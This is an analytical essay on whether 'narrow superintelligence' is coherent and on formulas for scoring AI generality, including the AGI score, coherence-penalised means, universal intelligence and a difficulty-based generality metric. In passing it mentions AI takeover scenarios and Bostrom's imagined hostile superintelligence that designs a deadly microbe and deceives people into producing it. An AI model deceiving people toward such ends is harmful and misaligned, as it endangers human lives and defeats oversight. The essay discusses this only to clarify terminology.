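In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set a very high standard for superintelligence. They assume that no person or real-world group could compete with a superintelligent AI in any practically important domain. Yet they say that the book mostly uses "superhuman" and "superintelligent" interchangeably. They need the distinction only for a story about an AI takeover, in which the AIs begin slightly smarter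 than people.

Another participant in the 2026 discussion pointed out that whether an AI is "overwhelming" depends partly on how well people have prepared. The same system, with the same intelligence, might take over a badly defended world but fail in a well-defended one. Someone else therefore suggested "takeover-capable AI", which names the danger directly without specifying how intelligent a system must be to pose it. There was also support for catchier words such as "hyperintelligence". If that came to mean something stronger than superintelligence, it would conflict with Schneider's use of the word, which already covers today's chatbots.

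## Is "narrow superintelligence" a contradiction?

Critics object to the phrase "narrow superintelligence" for four reasons. Some think it contradicts itself, some that it would make a pocket calculator count as a superintelligence, and some that nothing narrow can be intelligent at all. The mildest objection is that the phrase is coherent but misleading.

### The argument from the definition

The simplest argument starts from Bostrom's definition:

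1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.
2. A narrow system is competent in only one domain or a few.
3. Therefore, no narrow system is a superintelligence.
4. Therefore, "narrow superintelligence" is a contradiction.

Step 3 follows from the premises, but step 4 does not follow from step 3 alone, because it also assumes that every narrow superintelligence is a superintelligence. Adjectives do not always work that way. A toy gun is arguably not a gun, yet nobody thinks "toy gun" is a contradiction.

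Linguists call "yellow" a subsective adjective, because yellow flowers are a subset of flowers. Coulson and Fauconnier (1999), in *Fake Guns and Stone Lions*, give Hans Kamp's 1975 definition of the opposite kind, the privative adjective. An adjective A is privative if "No AN is a N" is necessarily true for a noun N. If AN stands for the set of things that the whole phrase describes, the two kinds are:

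- Subsective: AN ⊆ N
- Privative: AN ∩ N = ∅

"Narrow" is usually a subsective adjective, which means that a narrow road is still a road. But in "narrow superintelligence" it seems to remove the requirement of breadth and keep that of performance, so it acts more like "toy" in "toy gun".

The linguist Barbara Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, doubts that any adjective is truly privative. If no fake gun were a gun, the question "Is that gun real or fake?" should make no sense, and "real" would always be redundant. She concludes that listeners stretch "gun" to cover both kinds. In 1995, she and Kamp had proposed that people try to interpret any description so that it applies to some things and not others. Taken literally, "stone lion" applies to nothing, so listeners let "lion" include statues.

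Partee's other evidence comes from Polish, in which speakers can put an adjective and its noun at opposite ends of a sentence. They can do this with "counterfeit" and "imaginary", just as with "large" and "pretty", but not with "alleged" or "potential". This suggests that "counterfeit" is an ordinary subsective adjective, although Partee acknowledges that the data are less clear-cut than her examples. Guerrini (2024) disagrees in *Keeping Fake Simple*, holding that a fake gun is not a gun but is intended to resemble one.

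"Narrow superintelligence" is coherent on both Partee's view and Guerrini's. If it works the way Partee thinks "fake gun" does, the meaning of "superintelligence" expands to include chess engines. That would also explain why people who discuss both kinds of system start to write "general superintelligence", just as they might say "real gun" in a toy shop. If it works the way Guerrini thinks, a narrow superintelligence is not a superintelligence, but the phrase still describes something. Either way, a writer can't safely drop "narrow" later, because the noun alone may be read in its usual sense. Partee notes that when someone asks how many guns the law lets each person own, only real guns count.

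The phrase has another possible reading. Kamp and Partee also proposed that listeners normally interpret the noun first and then adjust the adjective to fit it. For example, a small giant is still a giant, but is small by the standards of giants. Likewise, a narrow superintelligence could be a superintelligence with a few gaps, like the one Sotos charts. A newcomer might reasonably choose this reading because it doesn't stretch the noun. But it would exclude every chess engine, so it can't be what Erler and Müller mean.

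Experiments also show that the adjective alone does not determine whether something still counts as what the noun names. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) used people's ratings of 798 adjective-noun combinations. People typically count a fake watch as a watch, but not a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill. A fake crowd of paid actors might count as a crowd, but a fake crowd of painted dummies less so. Asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, people tended to answer "Probably yes".

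### The argument from the calculator

People who accept the phrase still have to say which systems it covers:

1. If surpassing people by a wide margin in one domain is enough to make a system a narrow superintelligence, then everything that does so is one.
2. A pocket calculator surpasses people by a wide margin at arithmetic.
3. Therefore, a pocket calculator is a narrow superintelligence.
4. This is absurd, so superiority in one domain is not enough.

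One version of this argument uses squirrels. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on The Technium by *Wired* co-founder Kevin Kelly, claims that a squirrel can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years. *Superintelligent AI Is Still a Myth*, a 2020 Mind Matters article about the essay, jokes that squirrels are superintelligent, but Kelly wrote only that they exceed people "in that one type of cognition".

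Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He added that we don't call Google a superhuman AI, even though its memory is beyond ours, because we can do many things better than it can. That would also be a reason not to call chess engines superhuman.

One reply is to accept step 3, as Sotos does when he counts calculators as savants. Another is to require intelligence within the domain, not just good output. This needs a test that doesn't depend on how impressed we are, and François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, provides one in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He describes generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. A system can generalize only to something that neither it nor its creator could know in advance. So a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation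 doesn't generalize, and neither does a sorting procedure that has been proved correct.

A chess endgame tablebase is a good case for this test. It is a database that gives the result of perfect play from every position with up to seven pieces. Its makers compute it by working backwards from checkmate. It never makes a mistake in these positions, which no grandmaster or ordinary chess engine can guarantee, but it only looks up answers.

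| System | How it finds an answer | Performance in its domain | Does it generalize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Follows a procedure known to be correct | Far better than people | No |
| Endgame tablebase | Looks up a stored result | Perfect | No |
| AlphaZero | Searches ahead, guided by a trained network | Better than any person | Yes, to new positions in a game it has learned |
| AlphaFold | Applies a trained network to the amino acid sequence | Far beyond what a person can do unaided | Yes, to new proteins |

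The test separates the calculator and the tablebase from AlphaZero and AlphaFold, and it gives a reason other than breadth or performance for treating them differently. According to Chollet, the intelligence behind a hand-written program is its engineer's, and the program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

Deep Blue is a borderline case. Chollet groups it with systems that consist entirely of built-in knowledge. But under his definition, even such a system can generalize if it can handle situations its developers never encountered, and nobody had worked out in advance most of the positions in Deep Blue's games with Kasparov.

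By this line, a tablebase extended to all 32 pieces would not count as a narrow superintelligence, even though it would never lose a game it could draw, while the weaker AlphaZero would count. An engine that consults a tablebase near the end of a game would stop showing intelligence when its play became perfect. These odd results are tolerable if "intelligent" describes how a system finds answers, since a system that already has the answer doesn't need a clever method.

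A more serious problem is that this requirement is very easy to meet. Chollet describes a lookup table that answers each new case with the stored answer to the most similar old one. It generalizes slightly and, with enough stored examples, could master any video game. If any generalization is enough, this table can be a narrow superintelligence. A stricter requirement would have to specify how much more generalization is needed, and Chollet thought the deep learning systems of 2019 were conceptually similar to such a table. KataGo's losses to the ring trick also show that a program can generalize well to most of a game but badly to a small part of it.

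Lookup differs from generalization in a principled way, but there is no obvious point at which a system generalizes enough to be called "intelligent". The calculator argument succeeds against a definition that mentions only output, but it does not rule out one that also requires a good deal of generalization. Such a definition will have borderline cases.

### Can anything narrow be intelligent?

A stronger argument also uses Chollet's work, but attacks the "intelligence" in "superintelligence":

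1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently across a range of tasks.
2. A narrow system has skill at one task or a few and can't acquire others.
3. Therefore, a narrow system is not intelligent, however great its skill.
4. Therefore, it can't be a superintelligence of any kind.

Chollet defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new situations are from the old. Suppose two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that nobody told them about in advance. The one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) describes the idea as a ratio:

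intelligence = speed of skill acquisition / amount of experience, knowledge and built-in structure

The denominator matters because developers can raise a program's skill by giving it more data or more built-in knowledge. For example, OpenAI trained a program for the video game Dota 2 on 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

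In people, skill is good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using general abilities that would also help with other things. Chollet says that many people in the 1970s thought chess required all of rational thought. Deep Blue showed that a program could play it by taking shortcuts instead. Chollet argues that skill at a task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

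Chollet also distinguishes a finished program from the process that produced it. A network trained to play one game is a "skill program", while the training algorithm is the "intelligent system". The name "AlphaZero" refers to both. Its chess network plays only chess, but the algorithm learned chess, shogi and Go. However, the algorithm needed millions of practice games for each, so it learned inefficiently by human standards.

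Premise 1 is open to doubt. Chollet says he wants a definition that is useful for research, and does not claim that his is the one true definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to it. Someone who thinks great skill is another manifestation can reject Premise 1, and therefore the argument.

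Even if premise 1 is true, step 3 does not follow, because the range of tasks can be wide or narrow. Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum and thinks that even people are general only in a limited sense. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when the goal is the longest route. A limited range therefore can't rule out intelligence, because people would not count as intelligent either.

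Chollet does sometimes reserve "intelligence" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks across a wide range. With that meaning, step 3 is true, but the argument becomes another version of the argument from the definition. Breadth is now part of the definition of "intelligence" instead of "superintelligence", so the reply about adjectives applies again.

Chollet's definition therefore allows a narrow superintelligence. One example would be a system that could learn any new board game and become the world's best player after far fewer practice games than a person would need. It would be narrow because it could learn only board games, and superintelligent because it would learn them far more efficiently than people do. The chess engines that people usually call narrow superintelligences do not qualify under this definition. AlphaZero, for example, plays better than people but learns much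 less efficiently.

### How wide is a domain?

If breadth comes in degrees, whether a system is narrow depends partly on how one divides up human activity. Sotos's chart has 20 domains, but someone else could draw one with 200. Suppose a system surpassed people at everything except dealing with them face to face. That might be one gap on Sotos's chart, but on a finer one, teaching, nursing, negotiation and many other activities might each be a gap, and the system might no longer surpass people in "virtually all" domains.

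The problem is worse for domains that are themselves broad. In engineering, for example, designing a bridge requires understanding materials and soil, estimating costs, reading regulations and explaining the plans to the people paying for them. Persuasion may be even broader, because changing people's minds about a vaccine, a mortgage or a war requires knowing something about each subject and a good deal about people.

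The history of chess is a reason for caution here. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves. Human players do use these, but programs didn't need most of them. Persuasion might allow shortcuts too. A program could be better than any professional at choosing the most effective of ten fundraising slogans while knowing nothing about the charity.

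Chess allowed such shortcuts because its rules fix every legal move and every result, so developers could state in advance exactly what they wanted. Chollet argues that when an environment is too unpredictable for this, developers have to aim directly for flexibility. His example is driving, where even 30 million training situations were not enough in one attempt. Engineering and persuasion are at least as unpredictable, so a system that surpassed people across all of either field would probably have to be broad, and "narrow superintelligence" would be the wrong name for it. A narrow system could still be superhuman at a single task within those fields, such as choosing slogans or arranging the parts of a chip.

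This also weakens one of Sotos's arguments. He says that extraordinarily capable savant software for biotechnology must come before any superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel at biotechnology too. But if being superhuman at all of biotechnology requires wide knowledge, a system might reach that level only as it became superhuman in many other domains, so the narrow system would not have to come first.

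### Coherent but misleading

The remaining argument accepts that the phrase makes sense:

1. Many readers associate "superintelligence" with an independent agent that could outwit people at almost anything.
2. A chess engine or AlphaFold is nothing like this.
3. The word "narrow" does not reliably remove the association.
4. Therefore, the phrase leads some readers to false expectations.
5. Writers should avoid such a phrase if a clear alternative is available, and one is.

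Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. The reader who forgot that AlphaZero was superhuman only at three games is weak evidence for it, because that is one person's mistake. A better reason is that "narrow" describes only a system's breadth, not whether it has goals or acts on its own. Bostrom's definition doesn't mention these either, but readers have learned to expect them from arguments about AI takeover. A reader could therefore understand "narrow" perfectly and still imagine a machine that has its own plans but is good at only one thing.

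The main argument for the phrase is that a short name is useful. Erler and Müller, for example, need a name for the superhuman advisors they discuss. But "superhuman narrow AI" is only one word longer, and for a single system, "superhuman at chess" is clearer than either.

Some narrow systems may also deserve a little of the alarm that the word "superintelligence" causes. Bostrom imagines a hostile superintelligence that designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos thinks that malicious people with savant software and their own laboratory could design and make one sooner. However, "dangerous" would describe such software better than "superintelligent", since AlphaZero is just as superhuman and harms nobody.

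The argument is therefore a good reason to choose another phrase when writing for the public. It is weaker against specialists who define the phrase before using it, as Erler and Müller do.

### What remains if the word is banned

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a test for whether people disagree only because they use a word differently. They stop using the word and look for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute and isn't itself about words. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts, and if they don't, it was probably verbal. For example, people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may agree about everything else to do with Pluto.

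For disputes about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with a numbered term for each meaning:

- Superintelligence₁ greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains.
- Superintelligence₂ greatly exceeds people in at least one domain.

Sotos can agree with Erler and Müller that Deep Blue was a superintelligence₂ at chess and not a superintelligence₁. They don't appear to disagree about what Deep Blue could do, so their dispute about Deep Blue is over the meaning of "superintelligence".

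Chalmers points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between some people and factual between others. Someone who believed that beating the world champion was a step towards general AI would disagree on the facts with Chollet, who says that high skill at a single game brings us no closer to it. People can also disagree about whether a superhuman engineer would need wide competence, or whether savant software is a more urgent danger than superintelligence, and they can state all of these disagreements without the phrase "narrow superintelligence".

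The method would fail in a language with only one moral word, because banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. That is not a problem here, because people can still use "skill", "task" and "learning" without "superintelligence".

Whether "narrow superintelligence" misleads readers is also a factual question, but it is about the phrase, not the systems, so it does not make the original dispute factual. Wording can still matter, as in Chalmers's examples of "torture" and "terrorism", where the choice of word can change how people feel about an act even if they agree on what happened.

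A 2026 online essay makes the more radical claim that "superintelligence" explains nothing, even without "narrow" in front of it. Its author says that people who use the word are describing faster processing, more memory and instant sharing of knowledge, and proposes "super-equipped intelligence" instead. On this view, intelligence has exactly eight modes, which better equipment can improve but not add to. The author thinks the real danger is that familiar faults will do harm faster and on a larger scale.

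Much of this dispute disappears if we avoid the word "superintelligence". Bostrom's definition concerns how well a system performs, so a system that far surpassed people at nearly everything through better equipment alone would meet it. The author is right that the word doesn't explain this performance, but it can still be a useful description.

People still disagree about whether an AI could discover truths that no human could understand. The author thinks it could not, and says that output which nobody could explain to a person, even with unlimited time, might be noise but would not be intelligence. But output that is explainable in principle may still be too hard for people to understand in practice. The tablebase, for example, contains forced wins hundreds of moves long, and grandmasters often can't explain why particular moves in them are necessary. A person could in principle confirm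 that the moves are correct by working through every reply, but nobody would live long enough to finish.

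## Measuring breadth and performance separately

Researchers have proposed several formulas for measuring a system's general intelligence from its results on many tasks. Each formula determines how much great skill in one domain can offset failure in others. If skill in one domain can fully offset failure in the rest, a chess engine can score as high as a person who is competent at everything.

### One example, three rules

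Suppose there are ten equally important domains and human level is 1 in each. System A scores 10 in one domain and 0 in the other nine, roughly like a chess engine. System B scores 1 in all ten. System C scores 3 in seven domains and 0.3 in the other three, an uneven profile like those of current general-purpose models. The table shows their scores combined in three ways.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
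| Plain mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.19 |
| Mean with each score capped at 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

C's plain mean is (7 × 3 + 3 × 0.3) / 10 = 2.19. The cap reduces each 3 to 1, so the mean becomes (7 × 1 + 3 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.79.

By the plain mean, A and B score the same, and C scores more than twice as high. With the cap, B comes first, C is somewhat behind and A is far behind. The lowest score gives the same order but puts C closer to A than to B. The systems are the same in every row, so whether C counts as more general than B depends on the rule.

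The plain mean also requires "ten times human level" to have a clear meaning. Stockfish's blitz rating is only 1.3 times Magnus Carlsen's, but based on the same ratings, Stockfish would be expected to score over 200 points for each of Carlsen's. If a system played chess at Stockfish's level and scored 0 in nine other domains, its plain mean would be 0.13 using the ratio of ratings and over 20 using the ratio of expected points. With the cap, it would be 0.1 either way.

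The capped mean is therefore a better measure of breadth, because it reflects how much of the human range a system covers. But it ignores superhuman performance, so an all-round superintelligence would score 1, the same as B.

### Ten domains at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors published in October 2025, in effect uses the capped mean. It divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10 points each, which add up to an "AGI score" out of 100%. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it over about a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the results that rise and fall together.

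Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
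| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain covers several narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points for working out rules from examples. It earned full points for deduction (2), understanding what other people know or believe (2) and planning (1), but missed the 1 point for adapting to an unstated rule after being told only "right" or "wrong". Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, meaning they could not retain new information, such as the name of someone introduced the day before.

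Performance above the human level earns no extra points. A pocket calculator could get at most 3 points, 2 for arithmetic and 1 for quick calculation, and a chess engine would score close to zero. Full marks are harder to get than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, so most people with a college degree would probably score less.

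These results are now out of date. In August 2026, the official page of *A Definition of AGI* still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the 2025 figures. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on it, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.5. But the index can't replace new scores under that definition, because a higher total doesn't show whether a model has gained, for example, long-term memory.

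The AGI score has the same weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

The graders also have to decide what counts as having an ability. Developers make up for a model's missing memory by letting it reread long records of earlier work or search a collection of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide the weakness, since rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. That is a good reason to withhold points for memory now. But if a workaround ever did everything memory does, someone who cared only about performance would have no reason to withhold them.

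### A penalty for weak domains

An ordinary mean lets a point in one domain fully replace a point in another. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. The system gets 9 points from these two domains, although one that retains nothing may not be generally intelligent at all.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it uses a family of means:

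((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0, the result is the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root. At *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's final score is the average result over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

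The table applies this to GPT-4, GPT-5 and system C, with C's scores capped at human level.

| Mean | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% | 79% |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% | 70% |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| Average from *p* = −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% | 69% |

Fourati's ordinary mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the current figure in *A Definition of AGI*. The other differences come from the penalty. C loses little because its weakest scores are 30%, while GPT-5 loses a lot because one of its scores is zero. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary mean would be 3 points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55% instead of 16%.

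The exact penalty for a zero score is arbitrary. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. If the replacement were one thousandth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 31%.

Fourati's main reason for the penalty is that abilities depend on each other. Reasoning requires working memory, for example, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole. The argument is convincing for memory, which almost any long task needs, but less so for hearing. Suppose a deaf person scores 0% for auditory processing and 100% in the other nine domains. The ordinary mean is 90%, but the geometric mean, after replacing the zero as Fourati does, is 25%. That score would wrongly suggest that this person has a quarter of normal general intelligence. A better penalty would depend on how many other tasks a weakness affects.

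The result also depends on how finely the domains are divided. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is the average of its scores on five narrower abilities, one of which is zero. When Fourati uses a geometric mean within this domain too, the 70% falls to 19%. Finer divisions would probably reveal more zeros, both in AI systems and in people.

To support the method, Fourati notes that GPT-5's penalised score of 24% is fairly close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's penalised score of 7% is close to the 6% it got on a different hard test. This is weak evidence because a model's score on a test depends on how hard the puzzles are. Results on an easier set could have matched the ordinary mean instead. Fourati does not claim that the penalised score is sufficient by itself, and recommends publishing it with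 the ordinary mean.

### Every possible environment

Hendrycks and Fourati both rely on a list of human abilities and a choice of weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing either. They defined an agent's intelligence as its average performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

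The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent whose intelligence we want to measure.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward, so the goal is part of the environment.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, from 0 to 1.
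- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
- Υ(π) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

In one simple environment, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

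The factor 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight, which halves with each additional bit, so an environment that takes 5 bits to describe counts 32,768 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter could not give every environment the same weight because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits these four numbers but gives 58 as the next, which would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

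Narrow systems such as Deep Blue score low on this measure. Deep Blue's expected reward is high in chess, but chess takes a fairly long program to describe. If the program were 1,000 bits long, chess could add at most 2^(−1000) to the total, however well Deep Blue played, because reward can't exceed 1. Deep Blue can do almost nothing in other environments, even when the pattern is trivial. Legg and Hutter note that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until someone reprogrammed it.

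They compare Deep Blue with a very simple learner that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation. The learner takes that action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can exploit simple patterns in many environments, so it scores higher than Deep Blue.

However, the measure does not penalise every kind of narrowness. An agent that mastered only a few of the simplest environments could outscore one that mastered thousands of complicated ones. The higher-scoring agent would still be of little use, since the tasks people want done are rarely that simple.

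The weights also depend on choices. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The reference machine is another choice. Legg and Hutter expect it to make little difference, because any such machine can imitate any other by using an additional program, which is usually short. But even 10 additional bits would divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and a machine with a built-in command for chess would give chess a large weight. Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, accept that the choice may matter in practice. They also suggest limiting the measure to tasks of human interest as an option, but then someone would have to decide which tasks those are.

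Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. Legg and Hutter could not say how well a person would score, but they thought people might do no better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

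### Generality as a separate number

A single score can't show whether an agent is moderately competent in many environments or excellent in a few. The simplest remedy is to report two numbers, such as how many domains a system handles at human level and its average score in those domains. In the earlier example, A gets 1 and 10, B gets 10 and 1, and C gets 7 and 3. But these numbers depend on how the domains are divided.

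Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure generality using the difficulty of tasks instead of a list of domains. They illustrate the problem with relying on domains by comparing two agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. One gets part of every task right, while the other fails two tasks completely, so the first looks more general. But each task consists of four questions, and if we sort the questions by subject instead, the first agent fails every question in one subject. The second agent does well on the easy questions and fails mainly on the hard ones.

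They regard the second agent as more general, because for them a fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. They then define:

- Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*
- Spread: *S* = √(2 ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h* − Ψ²)
- Generality: Γ = 1 / *S*

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. It increases when the agent misses easy tasks and solves harder ones. The table shows three systems with the same capability on tasks of difficulty 0 to 10.

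| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

For the second system, capability is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the integral of *h* × 0.5 from 0 to 10 is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. A specialist that could do everything in half the domains and nothing in the rest would have this profile. It would score lower on generality, and calculating that score doesn't require a list of the domains. A simple assistant that could do every easy task but nothing harder would have low capability and very high generality.

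High generality also makes a system predictable. If a fully general agent solves one task, it also solves every easier one, whereas a specialist may fail at some of the easier tasks.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 48 people and 12 programs on letter series, puzzles in which the solver continues or completes a sequence of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed such steps but failed easier ones that followed a different pattern. On another test, however, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability.

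The two measures can also vary independently in people, which is evidence that the distinction is real and not just a way to describe machines. When 496 people solved mazes, the correlation between capability and generality (with generality adjusted for the range of difficulties) was only 0.03, though among people solving the letter series it was 0.36. About 13% of the maze solvers did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones, perhaps because their strategies suited only some mazes.

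The method's weakness is that its results depend on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that identify iris species from petal and sepal size. They measured difficulty first by how many similar flowers belonged to another species, and then by how many steps a certain kind of decision procedure needed to classify the flower. Switching to the second measure changed which program was the most general, and changed the most capable program from a neural network to a much simpler statistical method.

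That was within one narrow task. Comparing a chess engine with a person across all domains would require a single scale of difficulty for chess problems, poems and medical diagnoses. If the scale depended on what people find hard, a system that was good at hard mathematics but bad at counting objects in a picture would look less general than it might on another scale. The metric therefore replaces the problem of weighing domains with the problem of comparing difficulty across them.

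### Is every weighting arbitrary?

If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right to object to any single score, problems like these can't be solved. Their objection has four steps:

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments.
2. There are very many possible goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to classify and weigh them.
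3. A single score for general intelligence requires such a classification and weighting.
4. Therefore, any single score is arbitrary, and an equally plausible alternative will give a very different result.

They think the argument also applies to formulas like Fourati's, which stop great success at one type of task from hiding failure at others. The choice of one millionth to replace zero supports their view.

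The argument would be weaker if one underlying ability determined how well a system does at everything, because almost any set of tasks would then measure that ability and the weights would hardly matter. There is some evidence for such an ability in people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this pattern amounts to a single ability, and they ask why skill at recognising objects in a cluttered room should belong with skill at verbal puzzles. Their doubt is better founded for AI, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, a combination that would be very unusual in a person.

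Two alternative groupings of abilities allow a rough check of step 4. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten domains to two groups, roughly acquired knowledge and fluid thinking, and leaves out vision and hearing. Averaging GPT-5's scores within each group and then averaging the two results gives 56%, almost the same as before. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives half the weight to mental abilities and half to sensing and movement. GPT-5 has no body, so it would presumably score zero on the second half. If its scores for mathematics, reasoning, vision, and reading and writing make up the first half, its total would be about 39%. Plausible groupings can therefore give very different totals, though they don't always.

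Depending on how the domains are weighted, GPT-5's score can be anything from 0% (all the weight on memory storage) to 100% (all of it on mathematics). But no weighting can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well in every domain. Neither can Fourati's means, or any other rule under which improvement in one domain never lowers the total.

A chess engine and an ordinary person are a harder case, because the engine is better at chess. In the ten-domain example, A's plain mean is higher than B's if A's one domain has more than a tenth of the weight. With capped scores, A can't score higher than B whatever the weights are. A measure of breadth would therefore rate a chess engine as more general than a person only if it left superhuman performance uncapped and gave chess a very large weight, and both would be strange choices for such a measure.

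The ranking of B and C depends much more on whether scores are capped than on how the domains are weighted. C has the higher plain mean unless its three weak domains have more than 74% of the weight. With the cap, B is ahead if those domains have any weight. People who disagree about which system is more general probably disagree about whether superhuman performance can make up for a weakness, and better weights would not settle that.

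When two systems have different strengths of similar size, the weights decide which one ranks higher. Suppose one model scores 80% for vision and 40% for memory, another scores the reverse, and they are otherwise equal. Equal weights give a tie, and any change in the relative weights of vision and memory puts one model ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest in such cases, which include many comparisons between leading models.

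Even the clear rankings depend on which domains are on the list. A system that scores 100% in *A Definition of AGI* but has no body would score only about 50% under a scheme that gave half the weight to sensing and movement. A longer list could include detecting electric fields in water, which people can't do at all. This only means that a ranking has to be reported with its list. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Whether human abilities are the right list is a separate question.

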